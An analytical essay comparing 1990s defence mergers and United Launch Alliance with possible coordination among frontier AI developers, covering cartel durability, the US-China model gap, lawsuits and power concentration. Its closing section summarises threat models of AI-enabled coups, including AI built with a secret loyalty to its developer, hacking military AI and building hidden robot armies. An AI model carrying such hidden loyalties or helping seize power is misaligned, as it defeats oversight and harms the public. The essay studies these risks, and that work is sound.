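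The mergers do not seem to have made weapons more expensive. Spending fell in the markets they affected most, relative to the others, and officials there modified contracts less often. Carril and Duggan also followed 194 major weapons programmes and found that costs rose by 1 to 2% more when the contractor had merged, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Each of these checks has a weakness. Lower spending could mean that the Pentagon bought fewer items. The comparison of weapons programmes would miss any cost increase that affected merged and unmerged contractors equally. Carril and Duggan also could not observe quality, so a contractor might have kept its price the same but done less testing.

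Their preferred explanation is the Pentagon's power as a buyer. A contractor that overcharges the Pentagon risks every future contract. A similar threat sustains tacit collusion, except that here the customer uses repeated dealings to discipline the sellers.

The Pentagon's 2022 report likewise finds no strong link between consolidation and prices. Its greater concern is supply, since 90% of the Pentagon's missiles come from three sources. When the United States was trying to replace weapons sent to Ukraine, Pentagon official Halimah Najieb-Locke said that the smaller pool of contractors "impacts everybody's ability to ramp production" (Thropp, 2023, *Concerns over defense industry consolidations impact on production capability*).

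Mullins blames the shortage of spare capacity on decisions other than the mergers. The Pentagon favoured the lowest bids and did not pay companies to keep idle production lines, and the government closed many of its own plants. Between 1990 and 2001, the number of government ammunition facilities fell from 28 to 13, and the number run by contractors from 163 to 69. The two explanations overlap, because the mergers were partly meant to close duplicate factories. But even with 13 missile makers, companies would probably not have kept idle factories open without being paid to do so.

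### Sharing aircraft

Defence companies often bid together under teaming agreements, in which one becomes the prime contractor and the others take a share of the work. These agreements can let small contractors join projects they couldn't manage alone. When the partners are also rivals, they may have less reason to compete with each other.

The Justice Department raised this concern in its 1998 complaint against Lockheed's proposed merger with Northrop. Lockheed had about 67% of the F-22 fighter and Boeing the other 33%. Boeing had about 60% of the F/A-18, and Lockheed would have acquired the remaining 40% from Northrop. After the merger, Lockheed and Boeing would have shared virtually every American military aircraft in production.

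Suppose each aircraft earns $10 million in profit, which the companies divide in proportion to their work. If the military buys one more F-22 and one fewer F/A-18, Lockheed gains $6.7 million. After acquiring Northrop, it would also lose $4 million on the F/A-18, leaving a net gain of $2.7 million. The acquisition would therefore reduce Lockheed's incentive to win the sale by 60%, even though Lockheed and Boeing would still have different owners and managers. A minority stake in a rival reduces the incentive to compete in the same way.

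The companies abandoned the merger, so nobody knows how much it would have reduced competition. Contractors could still compete for one aircraft while collaborating on another. Lockheed and Boeing were already partners on the F-22 when they competed to build the Joint Strike Fighter, a contest Lockheed won in 2001.

### United Launch Alliance

In 1997 the Pentagon decided to support both Boeing's and Lockheed's rocket designs because it expected a boom in commercial satellites to keep two suppliers in business, but the boom never came. In May 2005 the two companies announced that they would combine their government launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), while remaining rivals in satellites and aircraft.

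Boeing and Lockheed Martin were the only two companies able to launch the government's medium and heavy satellites. FTC staff believed the companies' proposed joint venture would create a "durable monopoly", according to a letter to the Pentagon (Moiseyev, 2006, *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*). The companies claimed the venture might save about $150 million a year, but staff doubted that the government would receive much of the savings without a competing supplier.

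The case for competition was weaker than usual because the Pentagon already planned to divide launches between the two companies without competitive bidding. Moiseyev replied that the Pentagon could still give more launches to the company that performed better, and that the arrangement was due to end in 2011.

The Pentagon supported the joint venture anyway. It argued that a single workforce launching more often would make rockets more reliable, and that this benefit to national security outweighed the lost competition. The FTC accepted the Pentagon's judgement and voted 5–0 for a settlement that did not restore competition between the two rocket businesses. The settlement required ULA to cooperate with every maker of government satellites on equivalent terms, and Boeing and Lockheed to give other launch companies equal consideration. All three had to protect rivals' confidential information.

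ULA began operating in December 2006, and its launches were extremely reliable. But by 2010 Pentagon officials expected costs to rise at an unsustainable rate, according to *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* (Chaplain, 2014), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. SpaceNews later reported that the GAO estimated the programme's unit costs had grown by 222% over two decades. Costs rose partly because of the monopoly, but also because ULA had few commercial customers, which left the government to cover most of the fixed costs, and because the government had been buying rockets inefficiently, one at a time.

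### How SpaceX broke the monopoly

SpaceX objected to the joint venture in *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006). The venture made it harder for the young company to win a valuable customer. FTC staff doubted that SpaceX or anyone else could challenge ULA within two years. A new rocket cost over $1 billion to develop, and officials were reluctant to put a $1 billion satellite on a rocket without a record of successful flights.

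SpaceX built that record with other customers, carrying cargo for NASA and satellites for private companies. The Pentagon then began to reopen the market. In December 2013 it committed to buying 35 rocket cores from ULA but planned to let certified newcomers compete for up to 14 other launches. SpaceX sued over the ULA purchase in April 2014 and dropped the case in January 2015. In May 2015 the Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, about eight and a half years after ULA began operating.

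The form of the government's contracts could have protected ULA for longer. The Pentagon was already paying for ULA's capacity for eight launches. Chaplain warned that if competitors had to bid under similar rules, ULA could charge just the extra cost of any further launch, while a newcomer would also have to recover its overheads.

Launch prices have since fallen sharply. GAO's *National Security Space Launch* (2025) cites a study that puts the price of sending a kilogram into low orbit on a heavy rocket at $11,600 in 2004 and $1,500 in 2018. The Pentagon now plans to use three companies for its most critical launches. SpaceX succeeded with the help of a great deal of public money. The Pentagon and NASA have committed over $48 billion to SpaceX and ULA since 2008. SpaceX has since become dominant itself, and it now owns one of the frontier AI developers.

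The Pentagon's 2022 count of suppliers does not reflect this change. It lists only Boeing and Lockheed as makers of launch vehicles in 2020, although SpaceX had been certified five years earlier.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Defence contractors in the 1990s | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main customers | The US military, with 70% of Lockheed's sales and 80% of Northrop's in 1997 | Mostly private companies and individuals |
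| Spending | Falling | Rising quickly |
| Barriers to military work | Security clearances and a proven record | Security clearances and approved systems |
| Political position | Long-standing ties to the Pentagon and Congress | Heavy lobbying, and regular contact with the White House |
| Official encouragement | To merge | To agree on safety standards |
| What the companies did | Merged, and shared some projects | Stayed separate |

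The comparison works best for classified military AI. The government is the only customer for that work, and it can't turn to DeepSeek or Alibaba if the American companies all offer the same terms. The Pentagon currently wants several AI suppliers, but its record with weapons makers suggests that this could change. It encouraged mergers in 1993, opposed one in 1998 and defended a monopoly, the United Launch Alliance, in 2006. If officials came to believe that a joint AI project would be safer or more reliable, they could persuade antitrust enforcers to accept it, as they did with the United Launch Alliance.

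Contractors can have political influence even when there are many of them. Mullins traces the contractors' political power to the 1950s, when permanent military spending made the companies and the Pentagon depend on each other. AI developers' current government contracts are too small to create that kind of dependence, but the dependence could grow if agencies build their work around particular models.

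Rising spending removes the main pressure to merge that Perry described at the dinner. The Pentagon's 2022 report cites a study that found defence mergers averaged $10–11 billion a year during budget downturns and $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after the September 11 attacks in 2001. AI developers are under little of this pressure while investors and customers give them more money every year. A crash in AI investment would make the 1990s a much better guide to AI, because weaker developers might then look for buyers and officials might prefer a merger to losing their technology.

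AI developers are also harder for the government to control because they have private customers. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep most of its business, which a company like Northrop could not have done. But private customers have less protection from the developers than the government does. If the Pentagon's buying power kept weapons costs down, the finding is weak evidence about people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot and can't threaten to withhold a future contract. A bloc of developers could raise prices for them even if the government still got a good deal.

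The biggest difference from coordination among AI developers is that the defence companies merged. Carril and Duggan measured the effects of two bidders merging, so their estimates can't be used to predict how often separate AI developers would coordinate, or what that would cost. ULA is a closer comparison, because its parent companies stopped competing in one product but stayed rivals in others. But it is a single case, and the parents needed a formal joint venture and the government's permission.

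SpaceX could challenge ULA because it had customers outside the Pentagon and because officials eventually agreed to certify its rocket. A new AI developer can find private customers much more easily than a rocket company could, but it would still need government approval to compete for classified work.

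## Rivalry, outsiders and the breakdown of coordination

United Launch Alliance had its market to itself for about eight and a half years before the Air Force certified SpaceX. Most cartels don't last that long, and outsiders are one of the main reasons they end.

### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed research on companies that had explicitly agreed to fix prices or divide markets. These cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and a few survived for decades. A cartel among makers of the pesticide aluminium phosphide lasted only from January to November 1990 because one major producer refused to cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

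The review also covers what ended 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries:

| Main cause of breakdown | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Entry by outsiders | Just over a third |
| Failure to agree on new terms | About a quarter |
| World wars | 15% |
| Legal action | Just over 10% |
| Cheating by members | Under 10% |

Cheating looks much more important in four statistical samples of international cartels, where cheating and disagreement together ended 24 to 59% of the cartels. Those samples count open quarrels over market shares as well as secret price cuts, which probably explains much of the difference. All the samples are skewed because researchers mostly know about cartels that prosecutors caught or that left good records. The review also excludes tacit collusion.

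Stigler expected secret price cuts to be the main threat to cartels, but successful cartels often dealt with cheating by investing in ways for members to monitor each other. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that cartels that punished suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, while those with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were less likely to. Embedded evaluators could similarly help AI developers trust each other, but they would do nothing about a competitor outside the agreement.

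Five years is a long time in AI. Dario Amodei wanted only an extra year or two for safety work, so a slowdown could achieve its purpose even if it broke down sooner than the average cartel. A price-fixing scheme could also do a lot of harm in that time. But AI developers face outsiders who are only months behind.

### How far behind the Chinese developers are

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. Mozilla estimated a gap of about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The head of the Frontier Model Forum put the gap at four to six months.

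Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap between US and Chinese models in performance instead of time. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap averaged 10 to 15% over the year before June 2026, when it fell to 6%. By October it was about 3%. These percentages can't be converted into months, and a gap in scores can shrink simply because the best models are approaching the maximum score.

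The gap may soon widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months in late November, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying by distillation.

Whether a Chinese model can replace an American one also depends on the task. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models in one test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it was far behind when British and American government testers examined its ability to attack computer systems. A company can therefore use a Chinese model to build a website, but may have no Chinese alternative if it needs the best cybersecurity model.

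Chinese models are usually cheaper than American ones. CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model it considered. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Within weeks of Anthropic replacing Claude Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June, Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 in a general ranking of text models and cost 40% less. A bloc of American companies could therefore overcharge only for its newest models, and only for a short time.

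The Chinese companies are still small. CAISI (2026) reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, less than 1% of the revenue OpenAI expected that year. But revenue understates the pressure they put on American prices, because anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model without paying its developer.

### How long the leaders could hold back

Suppose the American developers are G months ahead and slow down to a fraction r of their normal pace, while Chinese developers continue as before. The Chinese developers draw level after

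$$T=\frac{G}{1-r}\ \text{months}$$

With an eight-month lead, the Americans could stop completely for eight months or work at half pace for 16 months before losing it. A four-month lead would give them half as long. Some customers would leave sooner. If these customers would accept a cheaper model that was three months behind, the Americans could keep them for only 10 months at half pace, starting from an eight-month lead.

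Chinese progress may also depend on American progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If a share d of their progress slows down along with the Americans, the time becomes

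$$T=\frac{G}{(1-r)(1-d)}$$

If American developers slowed to half pace, an eight-month lead over China would last 16 months. It would last 32 months if half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, because Chinese developers would then slow down too. That would be long enough for the pause Amodei wants, even without an agreement with China.

Nobody has a good estimate of d. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit the companies' own efficiency. The essay *America First* argues that slowing American developers would probably slow the development of open models elsewhere too, though it relies on one researcher's rough guess about Kimi K3.

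The second formula probably favors American developers too much. During a slowdown, Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already on sale, so they might catch up almost as fast as in the first formula. Once they caught up, they would find it harder to pull ahead because they would have no better models to copy.

Customers may also be slow to switch providers. Most companies in Demirer and colleagues' data did nearly all their work with one model. Some customers can't switch to certain providers at all. The US military, for example, won't run classified work on a Chinese company's service.

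### Meta and the newcomers

Meta is the American developer most likely to stay out of a joint slowdown. It signed the White House accord, but it reportedly opposed a standards body and has taken no known position on limiting the pace of development. Economists call such a company a maverick. If Meta kept training at full speed, the others would face the same problem as the aluminium phosphide makers, but from a competitor much closer than China.

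Meta may be a less reliable check on prices. It used to give its models away, but Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that it would have to be careful about what it made open, and it now sells AI subscriptions. Meta could therefore refuse to slow down and still benefit from higher prices.

New American companies could also undercut a bloc. Former OpenAI leaders founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and Thinking Machines raised $2 billion before it had released a product. A slowdown would give such companies an opening, because the leaders would leave good ideas unused. Levenstein and Suslow cite a similar argument that cartel members neglect innovations and so attract newcomers. But the leaders can hire the newcomers' staff, as OpenAI did in January 2026 when it rehired two of Thinking Machines' co-founders.

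### The lawsuits

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and has been suing it for much of the time since 2024. Apple, which put ChatGPT into its devices, has also fallen out with OpenAI.

| Case | Main claim | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Musk v. OpenAI | OpenAI abandoned its founding mission | Jury rejected the claim in May 2026 |
| X Corp and SpaceXAI v. Apple and OpenAI | The two conspired to monopolise AI chatbots | Apple settled in September 2026; trial against OpenAI due in March 2027 |
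| xAI v. OpenAI | OpenAI induced an engineer to take trade secrets | Dismissed for good in June 2026; OpenAI then sought $1 million in legal fees |
| Apple v. OpenAI | OpenAI took trade secrets | Under way in October 2026, with OpenAI making similar accusations |

Musk sought $150 billion in the first case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear the antitrust case, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋*, 2026). A judge has refused to show OpenAI the terms of Apple's settlement (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

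In the trade-secrets case, Judge Rita Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take anything (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). It was the second time the court had dismissed the case (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026). Apple sued OpenAI that same month, July. In October, OpenAI alleged that a former employee had taken files about an unreleased product to Apple, and asked for time to investigate (Law360, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

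These cases make a secret agreement riskier, because a company that sues a rival can demand the rival's internal documents. They also make it harder for Musk and Sam Altman to trust each other's promises. But the cases concern OpenAI's history, its access to iPhone users, and stolen secrets. None of these disputes would stop the companies from wanting the same price or the same law.

### Hiring and competing releases

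Competition for staff is better evidence of rivalry because it costs the companies a lot of money. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta hired several of OpenAI's researchers that summer.

Technology companies have not always competed this way. In 2010 the Justice Department accused six of them, including Google and Apple, of agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. Four later paid $415 million to settle employees' claims. A similar agreement would save AI developers a lot of money, so the huge offers suggest that they had none in 2025, or at least none that included Meta.

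Hiring can also make coordination easier. Researchers who change jobs know roughly what their old employer was training, which makes it harder for a company to break a shared slowdown in secret.

Developers also speed up when a rival gets ahead. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Altman reportedly declared a "code red" and moved staff onto improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than four weeks after Gemini 3. One would expect the opposite from companies coordinating their pace, although the episode happened well before their leaders called for a slowdown.

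### How feuding companies can still cooperate

Companies that fight in court can still do business together. Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from Musk's SpaceX in May 2026, the same month that Musk lost his case against OpenAI. This is weak evidence of a bloc, since helping Anthropic also hurts OpenAI. A better example came in September, when Musk and Altman both endorsed Amodei's essay on the 12th. Two days later, Musk's companies resolved their claims against Apple but kept suing OpenAI (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). By the end of the month, Musk and OpenAI's president had signed the same White House accord.

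An outside threat gives rivals a stronger reason to cooperate. The leading American developers face such a threat from distillation, in which competitors train their own models on the outputs of others. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about such copying through the Frontier Model Forum. The cooperation seems to have been limited, since the Forum's members were worried about antitrust law.

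Each company has a good reason to stop others from copying its work. But if the companies succeed, Chinese models will probably improve more slowly, and the American companies will be able to hold back for longer before customers leave. That would help a price-fixing scheme as much as a safety slowdown.

Cooperation against an outside threat can also outlast its original purpose. Swedish brewers built a strong trade association in the 1890s to fight the temperance movement, and the association then helped them run cartels, one of which lasted 50 years. During the Depression, the US government let industries write "codes of fair competition" in return for better pay and conditions for workers. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 1935, but American steelmakers continued to cooperate on prices. The brewers and steelmakers sold fairly standard products, so AI developers might find it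 harder to use their experience of working together for other purposes.

### How governments could shut outsiders out

A bloc of AI developers would last longer if a government kept outsiders out of the market. Cartels have often sought such help. Levenstein and Suslow describe potash producers that won export tariffs and citric acid makers that won protection from cheap imports. Japanese export cartels with active state support lasted 10 years on average, twice as long as the typical cartel. But state help doesn't always work. American salt producers had the support of some regulators in the nineteenth century, but new competitors could enter so easily that each of their cartels collapsed within a year or two.

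Export controls are the policy that most clearly affects Chinese developers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Ahmed lists the controls among the reasons Chinese models may fall further behind. But the policy has not consistently protected American developers from Chinese competition. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. American developers also disagree about the controls, which is hard to reconcile with a joint plan to keep China out.

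Governments could also restrict the models themselves. Texas and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. That March, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was state-controlled and recommended banning Chinese models that created privacy and security risks. This is direct evidence that a leading developer asked the government to exclude competitors, though OpenAI was lobbying on its own behalf and the security concerns had some basis. Private customers can still use Chinese models, as many programmers on OpenRouter do.

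Requiring a licence for powerful models could have a similar effect without mentioning China. Altman proposed this to the Senate in 2023, and bills now before Congress would let a regulator block dangerous models. Government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, which is a good reason to restrict it, but doing so would also remove one of the cheapest alternatives to American models.

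A regulator could reduce this conflict by setting the same safety test for every developer and publishing the results, but it couldn't recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded. Those copies would still limit what American companies could charge for similar models, though they would matter less each time those companies released a better model.

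## How coordination could concentrate power

A cartel that raises prices doesn't usually gain power over its customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts it has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual corrections fail. With AI, one of the main corrections is the option of turning to another developer, which helps little if the developers make their decisions together.

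### What a bloc could do that one company could not

Coordination could concentrate power first through control of access to models. A developer that keeps its best model to itself loses sales to rivals that release theirs. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and probably won't release the most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking, to the public.

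Those months could come to matter much more. The paper cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, the first four months will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates, which is about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If the leading developers all withheld their new systems for those four months, none would lose customers to the others, and only they would have the systems.

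Coordination among three companies would be enough to affect most business customers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs in 2025. Customers could switch to an open-weight model, but *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that people need a practical way to negotiate terms, change providers or get a decision reviewed, not just a theoretical alternative in the market. Chinese models do not meet that standard for customers who need the best capabilities.

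A bloc could also have more influence over the rules. If one developer tells legislators that a safety test is impossible, a rival that already runs the test can contradict it. If every developer gave the same answer, legislators would have few other experts to ask. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint and use their own systems to sway public opinion. It cites an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site meant to discredit critics. One company can do that alone, but in a bloc, its best-informed opponents would no longer oppose it. Developers still publicly contradict each other about how to regulate AI.

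Excluding newcomers benefits a bloc more than it benefits a single developer. A developer that gets a newcomer banned still has to compete with its existing rivals, so it gains little from the ban. Davidson and colleagues describe how a leading project could extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors on national security grounds, or sabotaging their training runs. A bloc could use the same methods against everyone outside it. Its members' control over access would last longer, because outsiders could no longer catch up within months.

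The last step is for the companies to take a common position towards the state. A government can replace one developer that refuses its terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, but it can't easily replace all of them. The companies could also become jointly dependent on the government. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes federal procurement rules, then still in development, that would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. Every developer that wanted government work would have to give up its veto over those uses at the same time, leaving the companies as a bloc under government control.

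Power could concentrate in this way without a coup. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, expects that elections, courts and strikes could continue but stop having much effect, according to Qureshi's introduction to an interview with her. A small group with the best AI would no longer need other people to carry out large projects, so it could ignore their objections.

### What the arguments for several projects assume

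Forethought argues against a single American project partly because its safeguards would be easier to remove. The project could promise to sell its models widely and submit to oversight, but its leaders could reverse those policies. Competition forces separate companies to sell widely, but if they form a bloc, selling widely becomes a policy they can drop together.

The research note assumes that separate projects would be "independent centers of power", but it allows some coordination. One of its suggestions for a world with several projects is to require a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. A public body could enforce that rule while the companies kept competing in everything else.

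Forethought's conclusion also depends on how it ranks the dangers. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) at under 10%, and acknowledges that many people put it higher. Someone who thinks the risk is 75% could accept all of Forethought's reasoning about power and still prefer a single project.

They are also unsure whether a merger would ease the race with China. Pooling American computing power might produce a larger lead and so leave more time to slow down later, but China might respond by speeding up or by trying harder to steal the technology. A bloc that coordinated release dates without sharing chips or research would not get the larger lead.

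Davidson and colleagues study a more extreme outcome, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country. They focus on systems that surpass top human experts in fields like weapons development and hacking, and identify three things that would make a coup easier:

- AI systems that replace soldiers or officials could be openly loyal to one leader, who would no longer need people willing to follow illegal orders.
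- A developer's chief executive could build systems with a secret loyalty, which would serve their owners normally until the moment of the coup.
- A few people could have exclusive access to capabilities that would help them seize power.

Concentrating power would be harder if several developers had similarly capable AI. Outside experts could audit each company's models for secret loyalties, and the military could buy from several suppliers whose systems monitored each other. Davidson and colleagues still see a serious risk even with several companies, because an executive or senior official in any of them could abuse a powerful position.

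These protections work only if the companies are willing to expose one another and their systems don't share the same hidden loyalty or flaw. Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on the second condition, warning that several military suppliers might all build their products with one developer's AI. Either condition can fail while the other holds. Bitter rivals might all write their code with the same compromised model, and a bloc of companies with entirely separate technology might agree to keep quiet about what they found.

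### Dangers that need every developer and dangers that need one

Whether a bloc makes an abuse more or less likely depends on whether the abuse requires the cooperation of every leading developer or only one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four developers each have a 50% chance of going along with an abuse. If they decide independently and the abuse requires all four, the chance it happens is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If it requires only one, the chance is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 93.75%. If the four always decide alike, the chance is 50% in both cases. Acting as a bloc therefore makes an abuse that requires all four more likely, and one that requires a single developer less likely.

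For n developers that each go along with probability p, the two independent cases are

$$P(\text{all})=p^n \qquad\qquad P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^n$$

With four developers, this gives:

| Chance that each goes along | Abuse needs all four, separate decisions | Abuse needs one, separate decisions | Either abuse, identical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 34.39% | 10% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 93.75% | 50% |
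| 90% | 65.61% | 99.99% | 90% |

If the developers are fairly trustworthy, as in the first row, forming a bloc makes an abuse that requires all four of them a thousand times more likely. But it also cuts the chance of an abuse that requires only one of them by 24 percentage points, which is the larger change in absolute terms. Whether forming a bloc is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of abuse would do.

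The last column assumes that the bloc is as likely to go along as a single developer would be. The actual chance depends on how the bloc makes decisions. When p is 50%, the chance for both kinds of abuse is 6.25% if every member has a veto that the others respect, and 93.75% if any willing member can commit the rest. A bloc that follows its largest member or a government is as likely to go along as that leader is.

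Letting each company decide alone is dangerous even when all of them have good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take an action that affects the rest. If each relies on their own judgement, somebody will act more often than is optimal, because only one person has to overestimate the benefits. Four careful developers deciding separately whether a model is safe to release would have the same problem.

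Leading developers can withhold a technology or fix terms only if all of them take part, because customers would otherwise go to the one that refused. However, a single developer can supply a government with tools of coercion. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI has greatly reduced the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and notes that several American police departments have deployed predictive policing systems with private companies.

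The other threats in this literature divide as follows:

| Threat | Discussed by | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less access to advanced AI for the rest of the world | Forethought | All the leading ones |
| A company that outgrows the state economically | Davidson and colleagues | A monopolist, or all the leaders acting as one |
| Military AI openly loyal to one leader | Davidson and colleagues | One, unless the military insists on several suppliers |
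| Military AI with a secret loyalty | Davidson and colleagues | One to build it, but every capable auditor must miss or hide it |
| Hacking the military's AI systems | Davidson and colleagues | One with a large technical lead |
| Secretly building a private robot army | Davidson and colleagues | One with a large technical lead |

Coordination among developers could either deny a leader access to AI or make that access exclusive. A president who wants AI to plan propaganda and find legal loopholes needs only one willing developer. But the access is exclusive only if every developer refuses to give opposition parties, courts and journalists anything as good. Independent developers would probably supply the president sooner or later, and would probably supply the opposition too. Developers acting as a bloc might supply neither side, or only the president.

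The two technical leads in the table also depend on what rivals do. A developer only slightly ahead would struggle to hack everyone else's systems or build an army unnoticed, because other companies would have AI that is nearly as good and could detect it. If the companies had agreed to slow down and one secretly raced ahead, the agreement would have helped create its lead.

A bloc offers less protection than the illustration suggests against abuses that need only one developer's help. A government that wants to monitor its citizens may not need the best model, so it could turn to many companies outside the bloc. If ten companies could do the work and each had an independent 50% chance of agreeing, the government would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one.

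### A bloc compared with a merged project

Two proposals show what a merger might involve. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes eventually bringing private developers into a US-led public-private partnership with allied countries. It concedes that this would concentrate development "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under direct government control. Such a project might take so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, even if the government nationalised no company.

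Fewer people have to consent to an abuse in a merged project than in a bloc of separate companies. The project's director and a few officials might be enough, whereas a bloc needs at least the heads of its member companies, who have different boards and investors. Both currently also need many engineers to cooperate, and some would refuse or tell a journalist. Davidson and colleagues expect this check to weaken as AI systems replace the engineers. Eventually, four people might be able to hide an abuse in a bloc, and one person might be able to in a merged project.

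A bloc is also easier to leave than a merged project. A company that leaves keeps its models, staff and computing contracts, and one departure can end an abuse that needs every member. Researchers who resign from a merged project lose access to its models and chips, and may have nowhere else to continue their work. Leaving a bloc can still hurt a company if the other members or the government punish it.

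A merged project and a bloc would keep different things secret. A merged project could probably protect its research better, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government. Forethought adds that it would also be a more valuable target, so it might face more serious attacks, and sooner. But the project itself would be hard to hide. In a bloc, current and former employees of four companies know roughly what each is building, but a tacit understanding among the companies may leave no document.

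A merged project has clearer legal accountability, at least on paper, because one organisation is responsible for what happens. Davidson and colleagues would have legislators and courts oversee it, and suggest that the legislature could approve its most senior appointments. Forethought worries that a project with enormous power could ignore such checks. In a bloc, each company is accountable for its own conduct, but nobody is accountable for the combined effect. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if the companies made an agreement, and even then a complex antitrust case could take years, by which time AI might have advanced far beyond the models in dispute.

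A bloc therefore seems less dangerous than a merged project as long as its members can realistically leave. This compares typical cases, and a well-designed merger could be better than a bad bloc. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to initial model training and safety testing, and requiring it to share near-frontier models with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Those companies' customers might have more real choice than customers of four developers with identical terms.

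### The case for acting together

A bloc could do the most good by preventing reckless racing, because one reckless developer is enough to create the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs in the period after AI can automate machine-learning engineering but before it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A lab that goes faster is more likely to win the market, and it bears only part of the added risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

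The racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they finish in 69 months and the risk falls to about 6%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only a little and the risk is still 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one under the common rule. If every lab kept racing but raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would be about 54%.

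The 75% starting risk is an assumption taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule still lowers the risk substantially, to about 4%, but that is a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The rule is also drastic, since in the main version it cuts the share of computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 0.06%. The labs' payoffs exclude benefits to customers and any harm to the public beyond the labs' own losses, so the model can't show that this pace would be best for everyone.

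Gan's result supports a rule that binds every lab, whoever writes it. But if the companies, rather than a legislature, wrote the rule, they would also decide how long everyone else waits for better medicines and cheaper software. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) makes the general objection that "good intentions are not a governance system", although Konwinski thinks many lab leaders are thoughtful and serious.

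In the model, the race could also slow without a bloc if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would voluntarily slow to the coordinated pace. Exclusive access would also be much harder to obtain. But Gan acknowledges that publication would be delayed in practice, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read the findings. Publishing everything would also give dangerous knowledge to anyone able to use it.

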